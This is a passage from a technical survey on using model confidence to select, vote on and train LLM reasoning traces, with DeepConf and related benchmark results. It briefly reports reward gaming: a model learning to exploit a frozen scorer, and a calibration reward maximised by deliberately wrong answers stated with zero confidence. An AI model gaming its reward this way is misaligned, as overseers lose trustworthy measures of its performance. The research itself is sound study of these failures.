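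as Kang and colleagues derive. Every token with more than an equal share of the probability goes up, and every other token goes down. For a vocabulary of four with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the gradient is +0.72 for the first token and −0.24 for each of the others. The same happens at every position, whether the leading token is right or wrong. There is also no natural stopping point, because self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

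The other version, a policy-gradient method, stayed stable. It uses self-certainty only to compare solutions to the same problem. If $u_i$ is the self-certainty of solution $i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}{\text{std}(u_1, \dots, u_7)}.$$

Solutions with above-average confidence become more likely and the rest become less likely. Raising the confidence of all seven by the same amount changes nothing, so the model isn't rewarded for becoming more certain overall.

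Even this version collapsed at the start of training with the original settings on larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model already tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made this worse. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and 16 solutions per problem prevented the collapse. The scorer also had to change along with the model, because the model learned to exploit a frozen scorer after about 100 updates.

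### How long the improvement lasts

The stable runs were fairly short. With 128 problems per update, one pass through the 7,500 training problems takes about 59 updates. In a two-pass comparison, training on self-certainty and training on low entropy reached similar peak accuracy. Accuracy then held with self-certainty but declined steadily with low entropy.

He and colleagues found that such stability may not last. Their main experiment rewarded solutions for agreeing with the majority answer. At first, accuracy improved as much as it did when they rewarded correct answers. With further training, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. This Goodhart curve appeared under every combination of settings they tried. Rewarding self-certainty also failed eventually, though more slowly than some other rewards. The different result in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* could therefore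 be due to the length of training as much as the method.

How soon a model collapses depends on its initial state. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) summarises evidence that the size of the training set matters and that base models with higher initial entropy do worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says low entropy is a useful reward only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand. Even then, according to the survey, training can eventually make a model overconfident, remove the words that link its reasoning steps, and damage its reasoning.

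The problem extends beyond mathematics to writing tasks, where confidence rewards push models toward common, formulaic text, according to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026). Rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately, rather than for being highly confident, can also fail if it's the only reward. When Tan and colleagues used only this reward, the accuracy of the models' answers fell almost to zero, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns the full reward.

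### Why training goes further than sampling

Selection alone draws every sample from the same distribution, whereas training on the selected answers changes the distribution that the next round samples from. Suppose each round trained the model to match exactly the distribution of the most confident of eight samples, with the confidence score held fixed. After one round, an output's percentile in the original ranking would fall below $u$ with probability $u^8$. After two rounds, the probability would be $(u^8)^8 = u^{64}$, the same as for the most confident of 64 original samples. Ten rounds would match choosing the most confident of $8^{10}$ original samples, about a billion.

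Real training never uses a billion samples, but a model can learn a habit from mild cases and take it further. Suppose that after finishing a solution, a model adds a useless but predictable sentence with probability 0.1, and after each one adds another with the same probability. A run of twenty has a probability of $10^{-20}$, so no realistic pool would contain one. But traces with one or two of these sentences are common enough to appear in training. If those traces receive a higher reward, the probability of adding another sentence might rise to 0.3, then 0.6, then 0.95. At 0.95, a run of at least twenty has a probability of 36%.

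*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a similar feedback loop even when the reward is correctness. Rewarding successful attempts concentrates the model's probability on them, so the model explores less, finds fewer new solutions and reinforces an even narrower set. When the reward is confidence, narrowing the distribution also raises the reward directly. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* adds that problems share network weights, so a change learned on one problem can spread to others. By contrast, selecting a bad answer to one question has no effect on the next.

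A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this drift, but it doesn't make the target any better. If the reward is the original model's log-probability and the penalty has strength $\beta$, Huang and colleagues show that the ideal trained model is

$$p_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up at about 0.99 and 0.01, whichever is correct. In the self-certainty experiments, removing the penalty lowered accuracy only from 61.2% to 59.8% on MATH-500, but from 15.3% to 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, below the untrained model's 9.3%.

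## Confidence filters and weighted votes over hundreds of samples

Most-confident selection fails at large sample budgets because a single trace with an extreme score determines the answer. The main defence is to return to voting and use confidence scores either to weight each trace's vote or to select which traces vote. Either way, one stray trace has limited influence as long as many others also vote.

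### Three ways to bring confidence into a vote

A confidence-weighted vote adds up scores instead of counting traces:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s\left(x, y^{(i)}\right)\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(y^{(i)}) = a\big]$$

Confidence filtering keeps only the most confident share of the traces, $\eta$, and holds a vote among those. Fu and colleagues mainly tested $\eta = 10\%$ and $\eta = 90\%$, with weighted votes. Borda voting, which Kang and colleagues adapted from a method for counting ranked ballots, uses only the order of the scores. The trace with rank $r$ out of $N$ gets a weight of

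$$(N - r + 1)^p.$$

With $p = 0$, every trace has a weight of 1, so the weighted vote is a majority vote. As $p$ grows, the most confident trace eventually outweighs all the others combined, so the vote becomes most-confident selection.

Suppose a model gives three different answers to one question in ten traces:

| Answer | Scores of its traces | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16.5, 16.4, 16.3, 16.2, 16.0, 15.9 | 5 to 10 |
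| 15 | 16.9, 16.8, 16.7 | 2 to 4 |
| 18 | 17.2 | 1 |

The rules then disagree:

| Rule | Total for 12 | Total for 15 | Total for 18 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 6 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 97.3 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 12 |
| Top 90%, weighted | 81.4 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 12 |
| Top 50%, weighted | 16.5 | 50.4 | 17.2 | 15 |
| Top 10%, weighted | 0 | 0 | 17.2 | 18 |
| Borda, $p = 1$ | 21 | 24 | 10 | 15 |
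| Borda, $p = 6$ | 67,171 | 911,234 | 1,000,000 | 18 |

Weighting by the raw score changes almost nothing, because the highest score is only 8% above the lowest. A sharper weight, $e^{s/T}$, magnifies the differences, and the vote then returns 12 at $T = 1$, 15 at $T = 0.5$ and 18 at $T = 0.2$. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with a confidence between 0 and 1 that a critic model assigns to each trace. To save calls to the critic, it groups similar traces that give the same answer and scores one representative of each group. This also stops near-copies of one argument from counting as separate votes.

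Kang and colleagues tested several exponents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using self-certainty to rank the traces:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH, N = 8 | MATH, N = 64 | GSM8K, N = 64 | CRUXEval, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ (majority vote) | 58.60 | 63.40 | 90.99 | 50.42 |
| $p = 0.3$ | 59.04 | 63.60 | 91.07 | 50.42 |
| $p = 0.7$ | 59.04 | 63.85 | 91.04 | 50.65 |
| $p = 1.2$ | 58.86 | 64.10 | 90.95 | 50.85 |
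| $p = 2$ | 57.94 | 60.02 | 90.90 | 51.23 |
| Most confident trace | 54.63 | 56.70 | 88.90 | 45.83 |

Giving confidence a little weight in the vote improves accuracy, but giving it a lot lowers accuracy. Even the best exponent beats majority voting by less than one percentage point in every column. The best exponent also differs between benchmarks, and on MATH it rose from 0.5 with 8 samples to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues recommend searching for the best value, which requires questions with known answers. They also suggest a simpler rule, 0.3 for up to 16 samples and 1.2 for 32 or more, but it would have slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K with 64 samples.

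### How strongly a filter selects

The share of traces that a filter keeps measures its selection pressure. If no scores tie, the kept traces follow the model's original distribution restricted to the top share $\eta$, and their KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log(1/\eta)$. The divergence is 0.11 when the filter keeps 90% of traces, 1.39 when it keeps a quarter, and 2.30 when it keeps a tenth. By the formula for best-of-N, choosing the most confident of 10 samples gives about the same divergence as keeping a quarter, and choosing the most confident of 26 gives about the same as keeping a tenth.

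Unlike most-confident selection, a filter that keeps a fixed share of traces doesn't become more selective as the pool grows. With 10,000 traces instead of 100, the cutoff stays at the same percentile, and the vote among the traces above it is only less noisy. In the limit, the vote returns the answer with the most support in that top share.

This is enough to solve the three-group example, where the most confident of 1,024 traces was almost always wrong. Keeping the top tenth of the same pool leaves 102 traces to vote, about five of them from the extreme group. The rest come from the group that is right 80% of the time, so about three quarters of the votes are right and the right answer almost always wins. If all the other votes go to the right answer, a wrong answer needs about half the kept votes to win. With $\eta = 10\%$, that is 5% of all traces, ten times the size of the extreme group.

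Borda voting favors confident traces less strongly than its exponent may suggest. In a large pool, it gives a trace at confidence percentile $u$ a weight proportional to $u^p$. The percentile of the most confident of $p + 1$ samples has a density proportional to the same quantity. An exponent of 1.2 therefore selects about as strongly as keeping the most confident 78% of traces, and an exponent of 2 about as strongly as keeping 65%. The four-point drop on MATH between those two exponents is surprisingly large for such a small difference, especially since accuracy on GSM8K and CRUXEval barely changed.

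### The DeepConf experiments

*Deep Think with Confidence*, or DeepConf, is the largest test of these filters. For every problem, Fu and colleagues generated a pool of 4,096 complete traces. They then drew 512 traces from it, applied each voting method, and repeated this 64 times. The five open models were DeepSeek-8B, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The main benchmarks were four sets of competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, BRUMO 2025 from Brown University, and HMMT 2025 from Harvard and MIT.

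Strong filtering can lower accuracy. Across 20 combinations of model and competition, keeping the top 10% of traces by lowest group confidence raised accuracy over majority voting in 12, by 0.26 to 9.38 points, and lowered it in eight, by 0.31 to 4.69 points. The average gain was 1.22 points. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by −0.21 to +0.73 points, with an average gain of 0.17.

Filtering by average confidence over the whole trace produced larger swings in both directions:

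| Model and competition | Majority vote | Top 10% by average confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 84.3% | +14.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 93.2% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 88.6% | +6.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 | 89.9% | 86.5% | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 74.0% | −8.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 80.3% | −12.6 |

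Across 23 combinations, including a science benchmark for three of the models, this filter raised mean accuracy from 83.0% to 83.9%. Weighting the votes by average confidence without filtering left the mean at 83.0%. With filtering, the two GPT-OSS models lost 2.1 points on average, while the other three gained 2.6.

HMMT 2025 and AIME 2025 have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The largest gain in the table is between four and five problems, and the largest loss is just under four. The average gain of 1.22 points from lowest group confidence is about a third of a problem per competition. Repeating the vote 64 times reduces the noise from sampling traces, but every repetition uses the same problems, so the results could be quite different on another year's competition.

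The best-known DeepConf result has the same limitation. When Fu and colleagues kept the top 10% of traces by tail confidence, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 97.0% with majority voting to 99.9%, a gain of about one problem. On HMMT 2025, the same filter lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%.

The choice of confidence score affects how much accuracy drops. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B lost 12.6 points with average confidence but only 0.9 with lowest group confidence. But for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, every score that Fu and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by at least 4.7 points when they kept 10% of the traces. Across all 23 combinations, scores from the end of a trace did best, averaging 84.5% or 84.6%. Filtering on the first tenth of each trace gave 81.9%, below majority voting, probably because the opening of a trace mostly restates the problem and plans an approach.

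### Accuracy as the filter gets stricter

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of traces that they kept, using lowest group confidence. For each share, they reported the best accuracy at any pool size up to 512:

| Accuracy (%) | Majority vote | Top 90% | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 64.4 |
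| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 77.9 |

The Qwen3-32B row looks like a Goodhart curve, because accuracy rises until the filter keeps only a quarter of the traces and then loses most of that gain. The strictest filter gave the highest accuracy in six of the sweep's 12 combinations of model and competition. In the other six, accuracy peaked at a looser filter and then fell, though in four of them it fell by less than one point.

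Fu and colleagues attribute the losses from strict filtering to rare cases in which confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. This fits the larger losses, since a filter can turn a correct majority into an error only if the wrong answer has a larger share of the vote among the kept traces than among all traces. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer traces to vote, about 51 out of 512 at the 10% setting, which makes close votes noisier. Varying the share of traces kept while holding the number of votes fixed would separate the two effects.

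A developer can't know in advance which combinations of model and competition will gain from a tighter filter. For DeepSeek-8B, going from keeping 90% of samples to keeping 10% never hurt in the sweep, while for Qwen3-8B it helped on one year's AIME and hurt on the next year's. Fu and colleagues recommend keeping 90% when stability matters most, which is safe mainly because it changes so little.

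### Stopping weak traces early

Filtering can also save computation if the software stops a trace when its confidence falls too low. In the version of DeepConf that does this, the model first writes 16 complete traces for a question, and their lowest group confidences set a cutoff. Each later trace stops when its average confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens drops below the cutoff. The filter would have rejected such a trace, so the final vote is close to the filtered vote on complete traces. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the number of traces reaches 512.

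With the cutoff for the top 10%, GPT-OSS-120B used 49 million tokens on AIME 2025 instead of 323 million, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Qwen3-8B used about half as many tokens on the same competition, but its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.1%.

Much of the saving in tokens can come from stopping when the votes agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off weak traces reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million. Stopping sampling at 95% agreement as well reduced it to 66 million, with the same accuracy.

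### Smaller pools and weaker scores

DeepConf's filters helped much less in a test with 128 traces per question. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared them with majority voting on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last row shows their own method, NeuralConf, which learns its score from examples.

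| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Tail confidence, top 90% | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Tail confidence, top 10% | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Bottom-10% confidence, top 10% | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

Keeping 90% of traces changed the result on at most one or two questions per benchmark. Keeping 10% lowered the score on every benchmark, at worst by about 25 questions on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pool was too small for strict filtering, since keeping a tenth of 128 traces leaves only about 13 votes. A vote among 13 randomly chosen traces would test this. If it scored well above 73%, the problem would be the confidence score rather than the number of votes.

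The confidence score itself can be the problem. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) measured within-question AUROC for five reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The AUROC of self-certainty was between 0.549 and 0.664 for GPT-OSS-120B. For Ministral3-14B, it was between 0.318 and 0.408, so wrong traces usually had higher confidence than correct ones on the same problem. The DeepConf scores also had AUROCs below 0.5 for Ministral3-14B. A filter that keeps this model's most confident traces would therefore tend to discard the correct ones.

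Asking the model to judge its own answers can fail in the same way. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) scored 192,512 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions by the probability the same model gave to each being true. Of the highest-scoring quarter, 32.1% were right, compared with 35.4% of all the answers.

When filtering helps in smaller tests, the gains are often modest. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), the best DeepConf variant completed 43.8% of tasks on a web-browsing benchmark, compared with 43.2% for majority voting. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with eight samples. DeepConf scored 33.4% and a plain vote at temperature 1 scored 31.6%, but lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote's score to 41.3%.

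### Learning from how confidence changes

A trace whose confidence rises can have the same average as one whose confidence falls, so NeuralConf uses the sequence of token confidences instead. It passes up to the last 2,048 values through a small neural network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1 that weights the trace's vote. The network's input doesn't include the question or the text. Liu and colleagues trained it on traces from 600 questions per benchmark, with labels for right and wrong answers, and tested it on different questions.

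NeuralConf separated right from wrong traces better than tail confidence did, and the most useful information was near the end of the trace. But this barely changed the vote, which gained about two questions out of 300 over majority voting on GSM8K and MMLU and about one on MATH. When one answer already has a large majority, even scoring each trace much more accurately leaves the result unchanged.

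*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a stronger result for voting that accounts for how confidence changes along a trace. Across all its models and datasets, accuracy averaged 5.4% higher than with majority voting, 4.8% higher than with DeepConf's average confidence and 1.7% higher than with its tail confidence. The gains were largest on AIME 2025. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) trains a verifier to estimate, token by token, whether a trace will be right. On three example problems from AIME 2024, DeepConf's average curves for right and wrong traces overlapped heavily, while the trained verifier's curves were clearly separated. Three problems are only an illustration, and a trained score may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

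### When a weighted vote can rescue the minority

Suppose there are two possible answers, and a share $q$ of the traces gives the right one. Let $w_R$ be the average weight of right traces and $w_W$ that of wrong ones. In a large pool, the right answer wins if $q\,w_R > (1-q)\,w_W$, or

$$q > \frac{w_W}{w_R + w_W}.$$

If right traces have an average confidence of 16.5 and wrong ones 16.0, the right answer needs 49.2% of the traces to win a weighted vote, instead of 50%. This is why weighting by raw confidence so rarely changes the result. Right traces would need more than three times the weight of wrong ones for the right answer to win with only a quarter of the traces.

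Iwase and colleagues get larger differences in weight by rewriting part of each trace. They delete the last quarter, let the model continue from that point, and give more weight to answers the model reaches again. On a set of olympiad science problems, GPT-OSS-120B reached right answers again 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3% of the time. Using these rates as weights gives a threshold of 25%. On AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5% and 61.7%, which raises the threshold to 39%. Both thresholds use rates averaged over many problems. The model reached right answers again less often on harder problems, so the method is weaker where voting most needs improvement.

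Training can make shared errors more common. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) trained four open models on mathematics problems with verified answers and then held votes over 160 traces. For Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the accuracy of a single trace by 9.7 points but lowered the accuracy of the vote from 55.6% to 51.5%, because the traces increasingly made the same mistakes. Filtering traces by average log-probability, with the share to keep chosen on separate questions, added about half a point to the vote's accuracy for the untrained models but only 0.01 points for the fully trained ones.

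None of these rules can get the question about Adam and Eve right. Only 15% of its traces are correct, so correct traces would need, on average, more than 5.7 times the weight of wrong ones to win the vote. The correct traces mostly have low confidence, so weighting by confidence lowers their share of the vote, and a filter that keeps the most confident 10% removes them all.
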